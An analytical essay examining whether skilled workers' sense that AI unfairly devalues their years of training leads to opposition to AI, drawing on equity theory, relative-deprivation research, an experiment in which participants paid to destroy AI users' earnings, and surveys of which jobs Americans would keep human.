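# Unfairness to people who worked for their skills as a cause of opposition to AI

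## What the grievance is and how it could turn into opposition

Generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound, video or code on request, now does in seconds a lot of work that people used to train for years to do. Many illustrators, translators, programmers and mathematicians object to it, some because they find it unfair that a machine should take away the value of an ability they worked so long to acquire. A self-taught illustrator who writes as lunchboxfeelings says in *affirming thoughts for creatives in an era of AI* that artists spend "years and years" developing a style, that companies feed that style to their models, and that "it loses its specialness" once anyone can mimic it so easily.

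It is hard to establish whether this belief leads people to oppose AI, because those who hold it usually have other complaints as well. The illustrator's post contains two. The effort grievance is that it is unfair for AI to strip value from abilities people worked for years to acquire. The consent grievance is that it is unfair to train AI on people's work without permission, credit or payment. The effort grievance could remain without the consent grievance, since the illustrator's style would be just as easy to mimic if a company licensed every picture in its training set.

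### Five complaints

Job fear is the expectation of losing income or work to AI, whether or not the person thinks this is unfair. In *Is AI Killing Illustration?*, Hohnstadt, who has run his own studio for thirty years and has had Disney and Coca-Cola as clients, admits that AI makes him "a little nervous." He is worried about the market but isn't accusing anyone of wrongdoing. A post on the illustration site Muddy Colors accuses investors of funding AI tools at a loss until working artists go under. But that complaint is about undercutting, and it would apply even if illustration took only a week to learn.

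Other people dislike the output itself. *Dream machine*, a 2026 paper on the creative economy, describes an "effort heuristic", the habit of judging an object's quality by how much labour seems to have gone into it. It also reports experiments in which participants rated works labelled as human higher for beauty, profundity and worth than works labelled as AI, and eye-tracking studies in which people looked longer at paintings they believed a person had made. This dislike is easy to confuse with the effort grievance, which is about what the maker deserves rather than what the picture is worth to the viewer.

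The remaining complaint is that AI takes the meaning out of the work. The illustrator Christoph Niemann, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2025), says he cannot make art "when I'm excluded from the most crucial moments." This complaint need not involve income. Hugo, a hobbyist who returned to drawing in 2018, had not drawn for a year when he wrote *can you still learn to draw in the age of ai*. He finds prompting a machine duller than learning to master line. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) likewise distinguishes economic displacement from the loss of activities through which people express who they are, and adds that AI may relieve people of tasks they find tedious.

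If these complaints really differ, different remedies should calm them.

| Complaint | What should calm it | What should leave it standing |
|---|---|---|
| Effort grievance | Pay or standing that rises with training again | A fee for training data; a secure job at a flat wage |
| Consent grievance | Permission, credit and payment | Plenty of work |
| Job fear | Secure income, or a good second career | Credit for work in a training set |
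| Dislike of the output | Labels, and a way to avoid AI work | Payment to artists |
| Loss of meaning | Control over which parts of the work the machine does | Money |

Payment for training data is the most useful of these tests, since it should satisfy people whose complaint is about consent and do little for people whose complaint is about lost skill. The test works only if the fee is ordinary, because a fee that replaced an illustrator's whole income would also ease fear of job loss, and possibly some of the grievance about effort.

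The effort grievance is hardest to separate from job fear, because a skill that loses its value usually pays less. But a person can have one without the other. A senior programmer with a safe salary may resent that a beginner can now match her, while a clerk with two weeks' training may expect to lose his job without thinking that AI has wasted years of his work. Surveys often don't distinguish the two motives. *Identifying Barriers Hindering the Acceptance of Generative AI as a Work Associate* (2025), for example, introduces a scale of attitudes to AI at work that combines moral objections and fears for the labour market into one negative attitude, so a high score could come from either.

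### Effort, reward and comparison

The effort grievance rests on a norm of effort-based deservingness, which holds that rewards should be proportional to the effort a person put in. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) reports an experiment in which people paid to destroy the earnings of AI users. It treats using a capable model on a laborious task as a clear breach of this norm, because the user gets the result with far less effort than someone working unaided. The illustrator's complaint is a little different because it is about effort she spent years ago, while the norm in the experiment applies to effort on the current task. A person could resent a colleague's shortcut without caring what happens to old skills, so hostility to AI users is at best indirect evidence of the effort grievance.

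The psychologist J. Stacy Adams, who worked at General Electric, proposed a theory that covers both cases. Adams (1963), in *Toward an Understanding of Inequity*, divides an exchange into inputs and outcomes. Inputs are what a person believes he contributes and expects a return for: training, skill, experience and seniority as well as effort on the job. Outcomes are what he gets back, which includes status and interesting work along with pay. In *Inequity in Social Exchange*, Adams writes the comparison as two ratios. A person feels inequity when

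(own outcomes ÷ own inputs) ≠ (the other's outcomes ÷ the other's inputs),

with every quantity as that person perceives it. The bigger the gap, the stronger the feeling.

Suppose an illustrator has ten years' training and a newcomer has one. The newcomer uses an image generator, clients cannot see much difference, and both now earn 30,000 a year. The illustrator earns 3,000 for each year of training and the newcomer earns 30,000. If training were the only input, the illustrator would have to earn 300,000 to match that rate. No illustrator expects this, so the simple ratio must exaggerate how unfairly treated she feels. Adams allows for this by making inputs a weighted sum. If a year's labour counts as ten units and each year of training as one, her inputs are 20 and the newcomer's are 11. She then earns 1,500 per unit and the newcomer about 2,727, so she would need roughly 54,500 to feel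 fairly treated. The grievance remains, but its size depends heavily on how much weight she gives to training.

She can make the comparison without the newcomer, because the "other" may be a group or oneself in an earlier job. If she earned 50,000 before image generators arrived, her return per year of training has fallen from 5,000 to 3,000.

The same arithmetic shows why a modest licence fee should not help much. If an AI company pays her 500 a year for training on her pictures, her ratio rises from 3,000 to 3,050, beside the newcomer's 30,000. What the fee changes is a separate comparison. Adams distinguishes people in direct exchange with each other from people who both deal with a third party. The illustrator and the newcomer sell to the same clients, and that is where the effort grievance arises. The consent grievance is closer to a direct exchange between illustrator and company, in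 which she has supplied the pictures and received nothing. (It fits imperfectly, since she never agreed to an exchange.)

The newcomer should be much less troubled. People can feel overpaid as well as underpaid, but Adams thinks they probably tolerate more overpayment than underpayment, because they can put some of it down to good luck. So the theory gives some reason to expect the grievance to be concentrated among people with long training and weak among people AI has helped.

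Adams's account does not settle who is right about what should count as an input. He describes Paris-born bank clerks who resented earning the same as provincial colleagues doing identical work, because they counted a Parisian upbringing as an input and the bank did not. Clients who want a picture by Friday may likewise see ten years of training as something that matters to the illustrator but that they have no reason to pay for. Norms also vary by country. Adams describes the belief that reward should follow effort as strong in the United States, "but perhaps weakening," and contrasts it with Japanese factories of the 1950s, where pay depended on age, education, length of service and family size.

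How people respond to inequity matters more for politics than the feeling itself. Adams lists eight ways to reduce inequity. People can raise or lower their own inputs or outcomes (four of the eight), leave the job, reinterpret what they put in and get out, act on the other party, or compare themselves with someone else. The illustrator can't take back her training, but she can work less carefully, raise her prices, leave the trade, or decide that the years were worth it for their own sake. The cartoonist Chatfield takes a similar view in the subtitle of an essay on mastery, calling 10,000 hours of practice "still worth it" although a machine needs ten seconds. Only acting on the other party, for instance by getting AI restricted, amounts to opposition, so people can have a strong grievance about effort without opposing AI at all.

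A case that Adams takes from the sociologist George Homans may show a grievance over unfair pay turning into opposition, and how much that can depend on circumstances. At a utility company, ledger clerks earned the same weekly pay as cash posters, who were younger, less experienced and in less responsible jobs. The ledger clerks thought they should get a few dollars more. Most did little about it, and a few complained to their union representative without much effect. The division later voted to leave its independent union for the CIO, a national federation. Homans hints that the old union's failure to fix the pay was the reason, but the vote may have had other causes.

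### Grievances are common and movements are rare

Research on protest uses a related idea called relative deprivation. People feel it when they judge that they are worse off than some standard they deserve to meet, and are angry or resentful about it. The idea came from surveys of American soldiers in the Second World War, in which airmen complained more about promotion than military policemen did, although airmen were promoted much faster, because they compared themselves with other airmen. Well-paid people, such as programmers, can therefore feel deprived. *Perceived Relative Deprivation Across the Adult Lifespan* cites a meta-analysis of 26 studies in which felt deprivation had larger effects than objective conditions.

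People can feel deprived as individuals or on behalf of a group, and the two seem to lead to different behaviour. *The haves and the have‐nots* restates the usual finding that personal deprivation is associated with poorer physical and mental health, and group deprivation with support for protest. An illustrator who thinks "illustrators have lost out" is more likely to join a campaign than one who thinks "I have lost out", who may retrain or drink too much instead. da Costa, Páez and colleagues (2023) make the stronger claim that personal deprivation produces apathy in *Social movements and collective behavior*, a review of earlier reviews.

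Smith, Pettigrew and colleagues combined 210 studies covering 186,073 people in *A Meta-Analytic Critique of Relative Deprivation*. In the better-measured tests, deprivation had a modest correlation with outcomes, 0.23 when both were at the same level (group feelings with group behaviour, personal feelings with personal behaviour) and 0.11 when the levels did not match. Deprivation therefore accounts for about 5% of the variation in the outcome in the matched tests and about 1% in the others. Anger seems to matter a good deal, since the nine projects that asked directly about anger or resentment had an average correlation of 0.34. A survey that asks whether AI has lowered the value of someone's skills, but not whether this makes them angry, will probably understate the effect of the grievance.

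Sociologists raised a more basic objection in the 1970s. McCarthy and Zald (1977), in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, were willing to assume that "there is always enough discontent in any society" to supply a movement that has good organisation and the backing of some established group. On that assumption, the reason one movement appears and another does not must be money, organisation and outside allies, not discontent. Their example is Medicare, the American health insurance programme for the elderly. Older people needed money for medical care. But a lobbying group created by the AFL-CIO, the national union federation, organised them only after the bill was before Congress and the American Medical Association had claimed that they were not complaining. McCarthy and Zald add that organisers may define, or even create, the grievance they campaign on.

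Grievances still matter. *Resource mobilization theory and the study of social movements* (Jenkins, 1983) puts group organisation first but keeps discontent as a factor alongside resources and political opportunity. Da Costa and colleagues report pooled correlations with participation of 0.35 for anger at injustice, 0.36 for the belief that the group can succeed and 0.41 for identification with the group, so anger is nearly as closely related to participation as the other two. However, many of the underlying studies counted approval of collective action, or a stated willingness to join, as participation. Actual protest is less common. In the World Values Survey, between 12.5% and 15% of respondents had joined a peaceful demonstration in the past year.

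### Four links

For the effort grievance to be a cause of organised opposition to AI, four things have to be true.

1. The feeling exists: skilled people do think it unfair that AI devalues what they worked for, as distinct from fearing for their income or resenting the use of their work.
2. The feeling goes with dislike of AI, so that people who have it are more hostile than otherwise similar people who do not.
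3. Dislike becomes support for restrictions, meaning agreement with a rule that limits how AI is built or used. Plenty of people dislike a product, or refuse to use it, without wanting a law against it. Others want the law out of moral conviction, an attitude held as a matter of right and wrong that does not change when the practical benefits do, and have no skill at stake.
4. Support becomes action, such as a strike, a lawsuit or a lobbying campaign.

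A survey can show whether people with the grievance also dislike AI or favour restricting it, but it gives little evidence of which came first. Someone who already dislikes AI for other reasons may use the argument about wasted years because it sounds better than "I don't like it". The evidence on relative deprivation has the same weakness, since 691 tests measured everything at one moment and 32 followed people over time. Smith and colleagues also accept that taking part in a protest can itself make people feel deprived.

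An experiment can settle the direction of causation. If researchers randomly assign some participants to face a person who used AI, and those participants become more hostile than the others, the AI use caused the hostility. Such a result helps show whether a sense of unfairness leads to dislike. But few laboratory volunteers have seen ten years of their own training lose its market value, their hostility is toward a user rather than the technology, and taking away a stranger's money is very different from supporting a law.

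Campaigns show support turning into action, which surveys and laboratory experiments cannot do. But they are poor evidence of motive, because unions and guilds ask for what they have some chance of winning. Copyright law protects works but gives nobody a claim to the market value of a skill, so a campaign may demand consent and payment even when its members mostly resent the lost value of their training.

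## An experiment in which people paid to punish AI users

In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (January 2026), Paweł Niszczota and Cassandra Grützner reported an experiment in which British adults could give up some of their own money to destroy a stranger's earnings. Participants usually had some information about how much the stranger had relied on AI. Unlike calling AI users lazy in a survey, punishing them in this experiment cost participants money.

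### The counting task

The researchers first recruited 143 workers through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and asked them to count one kind of emoji, such as frogs, in each of five grids full of other emoji. Each grid was harder than the last. Workers got £1 for taking part and 20p for every correct count.

Four of the workers had to do all the counting themselves. Another 89 could press a button on each grid to see the answer from a large language model, Google's Gemini, and the software recorded how often they pressed it. The other 50 had the same button but had to report their own use, and nobody checked their reports. Gemini often miscounted emoji at the time, so the researchers used only grids it had counted correctly. A worker who pressed the button therefore got the correct answer with almost no effort.

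The people who could destroy the money, called deciders, were 491 adults from a representative British sample. They looked at the five grids but did not have to count anything. Each then made 13 choices, one for each kind of worker: one with no AI available, six whose recorded AI use ranged from zero to five grids, and six whose self-reported use covered the same range. All 13 workers had perfect scores, which earned them the full bonus of 100 tokens, worth £1.

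Deciders had a new 40 tokens, worth 40p, for each choice and could spend up to 20 of them. Each token spent destroyed five of the worker's, so spending 20 destroyed the whole bonus. Nobody received the destroyed money, and deciders kept whatever they did not spend. Workers never learned who had destroyed their money. One of the 13 choices, picked at random, was then carried out for real.

### How much they destroyed

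On average, deciders destroyed 9.8% of the bonus of a worker who had no AI and 35.8% of the bonus of a worker who had used AI on all five grids. (The body of the paper gives 9.65% for the worker without AI, but its table gives 9.8%. The lower figure seems to belong to workers who had the button but never pressed it.) The average decider gave up about 2p to take 10p from the worker without AI, and about 7p to take 36p from the one who had used it on every grid.

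| Grids on which the worker used AI | Share of bonus destroyed, use recorded by software | Share of bonus destroyed, use reported by the worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 32.3% |

When the software had recorded the AI use, workers lost another 4 to 6.5 points for each additional grid they did with AI. Workers who had the AI button but didn't use it lost almost exactly as much as those who had no AI. So the deciders were reacting to how much work the model had done, rather than to whether workers had access to it.

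Deciders varied widely around the averages. Half took nothing from the unaided worker, and half took 20% or less from the heaviest recorded user, while a minority took much more. Deciders who often used language models increased their punishment less as the worker's use went up. Knowing a lot about language models or being keen on technology made no clear difference.

Niszczota and Grützner emphasize the first row of the table. Workers who said they had not used AI lost 11.5%, against 9.7% for workers whom the software had recorded as not using it, and the researchers conclude that deciders suspected the first group of lying. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The 1.8-point gap is statistically significant in the main analysis, but not when the analysis is limited to the first set of AI workers that each decider saw (p = 0.135). The workers also could not decline to say how much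 they had used AI, which probably made a claim of "none" stand out more than it would in an office. The gap reverses at the other end of the table, where workers who said they had used AI on every grid lost slightly less than workers whom the software had recorded doing so.

There are also two reasons to be careful with the main result. First, punishment was cheap. Only one choice in 13 counted, so a decider who spent 7 tokens on a worker gave up about half a penny on average. Second, the deciders saw the unaided worker first, before the instructions mentioned AI, and then a run of profiles that were identical except for one number. Many people in that position would guess that the number was supposed to matter. Without that hint, the differences might have been smaller if each decider had judged only one worker.

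Careless answers are less of a worry, because the pattern is much the same among the 267 people who passed both attention checks. Nearly 45% of participants failed one of the checks, and the researchers dropped their plan to exclude everyone who failed either.

### Why envy cannot explain the difference

Some of this destruction may have nothing to do with AI. A decider had 40 tokens and the worker had 100, and people often dislike having less than someone else. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, turned this dislike into a model, partly to explain why people in experiments will pay to punish others who take advantage of the group. In the two-person version, someone who has *x* when the other person has *y* gets satisfaction

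U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0).

The weight α is how much the person minds being behind, and β is how much they mind being ahead. *Fehr-Schmidt inequality aversion*, an online explanation of the model, describes them as envy and guilt. The model assumes that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead.

A decider who spends *t* tokens keeps 40 − *t* and leaves the worker with 100 − 5*t*, so she is behind by 60 − 4*t*. Each token costs her 1 and narrows the gap by 4, which is worth 4α to her, so she spends tokens if α is greater than 1/4. She stops at *t* = 15, when both have 25 tokens, because a sixteenth would cost her money and put her ahead.

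If α is 1/2, leaving the worker alone gives her 40 − 30 = 10, and spending 15 tokens gives her 25. If α is 1/10, leaving the worker alone gives her 34, so she does better by doing nothing. If α is 1/4, both choices give her 25.

The model therefore predicts that a decider will spend either nothing or 15 tokens, and that she will do the same for all 13 workers, because each worker had 100 tokens and her α doesn't change from one worker to the next. So envy of this sort can explain why people took money from the unaided worker, but not why they took 26 points more from the heaviest AI user. The extra punishment must come from how the worker earned the money.

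The model does not explain the unaided worker's losses very well either. If every burner had spent 15 tokens, destroying 75% of the bonus, about 13% of deciders would have been enough to produce the average loss of 9.8%. But some deciders destroyed the whole bonus, which left them with 20 tokens and the worker with none, so they were not trying to make the payoffs equal. The model's predictions also depend on whether people counted their participation fees, which were £2.25 for deciders and £1 for workers. A decider who counted them would have started ahead, with £2.65 against £2.00, and the model would then predict no burning. Some of the baseline burning is probably nastiness, and Niszczota and Grützner cite older games in which people destroyed each other's money for no apparent reason.

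Adams's equity theory fits the AI workers better because it counts inputs as well as outcomes, and the heavy user got the same bonus for much less counting. But the deciders were bystanders who had not counted any emoji. They got their 40 tokens for reading a few pages, so judged by effort, they deserved their money less than most of the people they were punishing. The experiment is good evidence that many people think rewards should be earned through effort and will enforce that norm when doing so costs them little. It cannot show how people feel when they have done the work themselves without AI.

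*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports an experiment in which people scored 20 real profiles showing other workers' accuracy and use of AI. These evaluators had already done a job in which their own use of AI was open to judgement. They gave lower scores to workers who had relied more on AI, so going through the same experience had not made them lenient. However, they earned money for predicting how many answers each worker would get right in a second job, so a low score may have meant that they expected the worker to do badly without AI, not that they thought him unfair.

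### Undeserving, or just worse at the job

Most research on how people judge AI users has the same ambiguity. In the emoji experiment, deciders who thought a worker lazy destroyed more of his money (a correlation of 0.43), and so did deciders who thought him less competent (0.37 in absolute value). They gave these ratings just after choosing how much to destroy, so they may have been justifying their choice. Of the two judgments, only laziness has much to do with effort and reward.

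In *A Costly Co-Pilot?*, a set of four studies in three countries, 1,219 participants compared people who had used AI for a task with people who had done it unaided. They judged the AI users to have worse moral character, to be less attractive as partners in a joint project, and to deserve the outcome less. Differences in perceived effort accounted for all three judgments. Of the findings from these experiments, the one about deservingness comes closest to the belief behind the effort grievance, although it concerns effort on a single task.

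At work, people seem to expect this sort of judgement. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with more than 4,400 people. Dolan (2025) describes them in *People who use AI may pay a social price*. In the first, 497 people imagined using either an AI tool or an ordinary software dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected colleagues to think them lazier and easier to replace, and said they would be less willing to admit what they had used. In the second, 1,215 people read about employees who had help from AI, from a colleague or from no one. They rated the AI users lazier and less competent than the other employees. Help from a colleague also saves effort, so something about AI must have added to the penalty.

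The other two experiments make the penalty look less like a matter of principle. In one, 1,718 people acted as hiring managers whose pay depended on how well their candidate performed. Managers who did not use AI tended to choose candidates who did not use it, while managers who used it often tended to prefer daily users. In the last experiment, the penalty disappeared when the job was digital and well suited to AI, such as sending personalised emails, and AI users came out slightly ahead. Someone who thinks rewards should be earned through effort should object to AI use most where it works best. The hiring managers seem instead to have been judging who would do the job well.

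Reif told Dolan that the penalty might be weaker between people who know each other, because her evaluators were reacting to strangers. *The AI Penalization Effect* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to doubt this. Participants imagined running a small business and hiring a graphic designer for about an hour's work. They offered $47 on average when nothing suggested the designer would use AI, and $33 when she had asked to use it and they had agreed. In another study, some participants imagined having worked with the designer for four years. They paid her more in general, but using AI still lowered her pay by $13, compared with $12 for a new designer. These payments were hypothetical, but the researchers also found the effect with real gig workers and real money.

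Participants paid less to designers who had used AI partly because they thought those designers deserved less credit. *The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, covers 13 studies and 4,956 people. It traces the lower pay to perceptions of the worker's effort and agency, meaning how far the worker was the source of the main idea. Workers who kept the creative core of the task for themselves avoided most of the pay cut. This suggests that people will accept a good deal of saved effort if the part they care about still comes from the person.

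Effort can also matter as evidence of someone's motives. *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports that using AI did not consistently harm others' view of a person's character across all kinds of task. It did the most harm in tasks that are part of a relationship, and the researchers think this is because saving effort there makes a person look less sincere and caring. In two studies with 399 people, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) found that labelling a message as AI-assisted did not necessarily make the sender look bad, but it made messages such as a warm thank-you note weaker evidence about the sender.

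This explanation does not easily fit the emoji experiment, because counting frogs for a researcher shows nobody that you care about them. The idea that the worker had not earned the money seems to explain that result better. But people can also judge AI users by how much they seem to care, so a general finding that "people think less of AI users" mixes at least three things: a belief about what the users deserve, a guess about their ability, and a reading of their feelings. Only the first is part of the effort grievance.

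### When the label is on the work

In other experiments, people judge work labeled as AI-made instead of judging a person who used AI. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports the largest set, 16 experiments with 27,491 people run between March 2023 and June 2024. Participants read poems and stories written by ChatGPT, which some believed were by a person and others believed were by AI. The AI label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing*, from Michigan Ross, the business school where Berg works. The researchers tried changing the story's point of view, giving the AI a human character and presenting the work as a collaboration, but none of these changes reliably reduced the penalty.

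Readers gave the lower ratings mainly because they found the writing less authentic. In one of the experiments, perceived effort explained the difference best, but effort mattered there as part of what makes a story worth reading, so this is still dislike of the output.

The penalty also seems to weaken when money is involved. In one of the 16 experiments, participants could give up a ten-cent bonus to read another sample, and the label made no difference to whether they did. In a separate experiment with 654 Americans (Abel and Johnson, 2025), readers rated a short story lower when it was labelled as AI-generated but were willing to pay as much for the ending. The emoji deciders are therefore unusual in having given up even a little, and they did it to punish a person rather than to avoid a text.

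In *When AI Does the Work*, Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026) studied how labelling work as AI-made affects people's own wish to contribute. They ran an experiment on representative samples of 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people. Everyone rated the same three slogans for a campaign to get people to drink more water, but half believed that a marketing professional had written them and half that AI software had. At the end, participants could suggest a slogan of their own.

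Those who thought AI had written the slogans found the task slightly less meaningful, by about 0.07 standard deviations. They were also 3.4 percentage points less likely to offer a slogan, which about 26% of people did. This drop came mainly from the Dutch sample, where it was about 4.5 points. In the United States it was under one point and could easily have been chance, although the difference between the two countries was not statistically significant.

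Abel and Johnson had found the opposite: participants who believed their story was written by AI typed about 19% more words in a follow-up task. Nikolova and her co-authors point out that participants chose whether to do that task, so the two results are hard to compare. Together they weakly support the idea that AI discourages people from trying, which is closer to the complaint about lost meaning than to the one about lost value.

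### Skills that take years

Counting emoji takes no training. A worker who pressed the button saved a few minutes of tedious work and did not make anyone's hard-won skill less valuable.

Some studies have found a penalty for using AI in skilled professions too. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, had reviewers assess identical computer code and told some of them that the engineer had used AI. Those reviewers rated the engineer's competence 9% lower on average. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people looked at advertisements for fictional family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never did, and were less willing to book an appointment with them. In both studies, though, people were rating how good the professional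 was, and a patient who avoids a doctor who uses AI is probably thinking of his own health, not the years other doctors spent in medical school.

There is little sign that observers penalise experienced workers less than beginners for using AI, as they might if they gave credit for effort made long ago. Reif had thought that judgements might differ between an employee of 25 and one over 40, but they did not. Acar and colleagues found a heavier penalty for older engineers. Age is a poor measure of training, and neither study set out to test whether past effort earns credit, but the results suggest that observers judge the current task rather than past training. People who trained for years may weigh those years much more heavily than onlookers do.

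The deciders could also punish only the person who had used AI, not Google, which made the model. Niszczota and Grützner think the punishment was directed at the user's character more than at the technology. Someone can look down on a colleague for letting a chatbot write his reports and still want the chatbot to be legal. Someone who blames the user may even be less inclined to blame the company.

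## Which jobs Americans think AI should not do

The deciders in the emoji experiment punished strangers for saving a few minutes of dull counting. If the public shares this resentment of skipped effort, it should affect which jobs people want to keep for humans. They should object more to a machine replacing a biostatistician than to one replacing a file clerk.

For *Performance or Principle* (October 2025), Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School surveyed 2,357 American adults. They chose the sample to match the population in age, gender, ethnicity and politics. Each person rated ten occupations picked at random from a list of 940, for a total of 23,570 ratings, or about 25 per occupation.

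In the study described in *Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026), people read the title and description of a job from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. They said whether AI, with its current capabilities, should help workers with the job's core tasks, and whether it should do those tasks entirely. They then imagined an AI that could "outperform humans in core tasks in this job" at much lower cost, and answered again.

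The second round separates doubts about performance from objections of principle. Someone who thinks AI makes too many mistakes to do a planner's job should drop the objection when told that it makes fewer than a planner does, but someone who objects on principle to a machine leading a congregation should still object however well it performs.

With AI as it stood in 2025, most raters supported full automation for 30% of occupations, or about 280. For the better and cheaper AI, they supported it for 58%, or nearly 550. Each job had only about 25 raters, so chance could easily decide a close result, and the totals are more reliable than the result for any one occupation. *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), an article on the study, reports 94% support for using today's AI to help workers and nearly 96% for using the advanced AI.

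For the other 42% of occupations, support for using even a superior AI fell short of a majority. These include nuclear reactor operators, sports medicine physicians and bakers, and people seem to have been undecided about many of them. To find the jobs that people objected on principle to giving to AI, Friis and Riley used seven statements, such as "No matter how advanced AI becomes, this job should remain off-limits to machines." They averaged the answers into a moral repugnance score from 1 to 7, and counted a job as off-limits only if the whole 95% confidence interval of its score lay above the midpoint of 4. About 12% of occupations met this test. The test is strict with so few raters, so 12% probably underestimates the share of jobs that people would, on balance, rather keep human.

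### Years of training

*Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a post on the economics blog Market Design, lists scores from both ends of the scale. The last column shows how Americans usually enter each job.

| Occupation | Repugnance score | Usual training |
|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | Often a postgraduate degree, though some churches require none |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Little beyond school |
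| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Master's degree and supervised practice |
| Administrative law judges | 5.62 | Law degree and years of legal work |
| Athletes | 5.52 | Years of practice, no formal qualification |
| Biostatisticians | 2.54 | Master's degree or doctorate |
| Switchboard operators | 2.52 | Short training on the job |
| Transportation planners | 2.38 | Bachelor's or master's degree |
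| Search marketing strategists | 2.31 | Usually a bachelor's degree |
| File clerks | 2.17 | Short training on the job |

Years of training explain little of this. Biostatisticians, who spend six years or more at university, score almost exactly the same as switchboard operators. Childcare workers come second overall, though they need the least training of any job in the top half of the table.

The ten jobs at the extremes may not reveal a tendency among the other 930. According to the paper's abstract, the occupations in which the public resists AI tend to pay more and to employ more White and female workers. Pay usually rises with training, so resistance may too. But well-paid jobs also tend to involve decisions about other people's health, money or freedom, and people may want a human to make those decisions regardless of how much training the job takes. O*NET grades every occupation by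 how much preparation it needs, so a researcher with the ratings could check whether, among jobs with similar levels of care and responsibility, people resist AI more in those that need longer training.

The rise from 30% to 58% is stronger evidence against the effort grievance as a public norm. An AI that does a job better than a trained person, at a much lower price, would destroy the market value of the training. If the public resented that, the second description should have reduced support for automating skilled jobs, or at least not increased it. Berkman Klein Center's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) reports Riley's conclusion that resistance comes from doubts about feasibility and not from ethical objections to devaluing human labour, which are close to the effort grievance.

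The survey doesn't quite support that conclusion. Its description of the better AI left out what would happen to people who had already trained, and respondents may not have thought about them. More importantly, Friis and Riley didn't ask people about automating their own occupations. Riley expects some people to be less comfortable once the change is no longer "a thought experiment." A transportation planner may be happy to see biostatistics automated but furious if planning is. The survey is therefore good evidence that most Americans don't defend other people's skills just because they were hard to acquire, but almost no evidence of how skilled people feel about their own.

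What the refused jobs do share is contact with people. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* names caregiving, emotional labour, public speaking and spiritual leadership as the common threads. It also describes "moral friction zones", jobs that AI could do but that people don't want it to do, such as school psychologist and fraud examiner. Answers to open questions in Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce* point the same way. Respondents of all ages and both parties named nursing, teaching, therapy and caregiving as work in which AI cannot stand in for a person. (Many of them meant that AI can't do this work, which is a weaker claim than that it shouldn't.)

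Artists are also in the refused 12%, along with athletes and funeral directors. Athletes suggest an explanation other than the effort grievance, even for artists, who look like its best case because people know that drawing well takes years. Spectators come to a race to see what a person can do, so a machine that runs faster than a sprinter doesn't make it pointless. Audiences may feel the same about pictures, and Riley says that in some markets people care as much about how a thing was made as about how cheap it was. One statement on the repugnance scale is about feeling "betrayed" on finding out that AI had done the work. That statement would pick up the audience's dislike of AI art, as with the lower ratings for stories labelled as AI-written, even if nobody was thinking about the artist's training.

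Skilled workers make finer distinctions about AI in their own work. Downes and colleagues interviewed academics and communications professionals about where they did and did not use generative AI. One academic would let it find the key points for a lecture but not write the lecture, because "that wouldn't be my contribution." A marketer would use it to extend an existing promotional image but not to make a whole show poster. The researchers recorded unfairness among the objections, but the reasons they quote are mostly about honesty, authenticity and trust. The interviewees were explaining their own choices, and they may have no view on whether others should be allowed to use AI.

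Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, looked for the qualities that make people accept or reject a use of AI. They tested twelve candidates on 120 people and kept the five that best predicted acceptance: whether the use seems risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural, or likely to reduce accountability. Then 589 Americans considered various uses from a list of 100, ticking the qualities that applied to each and rating how acceptable it was. The five qualities predicted the average ratings very accurately, even for uses left out when fitting the model. None of the five is about fairness to the people whose work AI takes over. However, only ten of the 100 uses came under work and employment, so an objection about lost skill had little chance to show up.

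### Opposition that benefits would not change

An average can conceal a minority with very strong views. The file clerks' score of 2.17 is the lowest in the table, but Friis and Riley would have got the same score if nearly a fifth of raters had answered 7 to every statement and everyone else had answered 1. Such a minority could matter a great deal to politics, because moral convictions lead people to act. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, a review of the research, links these convictions to collective action, even when it requires personal sacrifice, and to an unwillingness to look for information that might correct them.

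Psychologists measure this kind of opposition with a question that Baron and Spranca developed for research on sacred values. It asks whether a practice should be prohibited "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks." A person who agrees is insensitive to consequences. *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, by Scott, Inbar and Rozin, reports that 64% of a representative American sample opposed genetically modified food. Of these opponents, 71% agreed that it should be banned regardless of the benefits and risks, or 45% of the whole sample. Inbar, Scott and Rozin later asked the question of 1,599 people in three countries, according to Market Design's *Repugnance and consequence-insensitivity (in connection to opposition to genetically-engineered food)* (2025). Among opponents, 81% in the United States, 87% in Germany and 93% in France were insensitive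 to consequences. These people favoured restrictive policies more than other opponents did and were more willing to take part in activism.

Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, Inbar and other psychologists applied the method to AI in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, starting with news headlines. In 69,890 American headlines from 2018 to 2024, moral language was about as common for AI as for genetically modified food and vaccines. According to a summary reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), AI ranked slightly above both, and moral language about it rose most sharply within weeks of the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. But headlines show how journalists write, and a controversial new product will attract words like "harm" and "cheat" whatever the public thinks of it.

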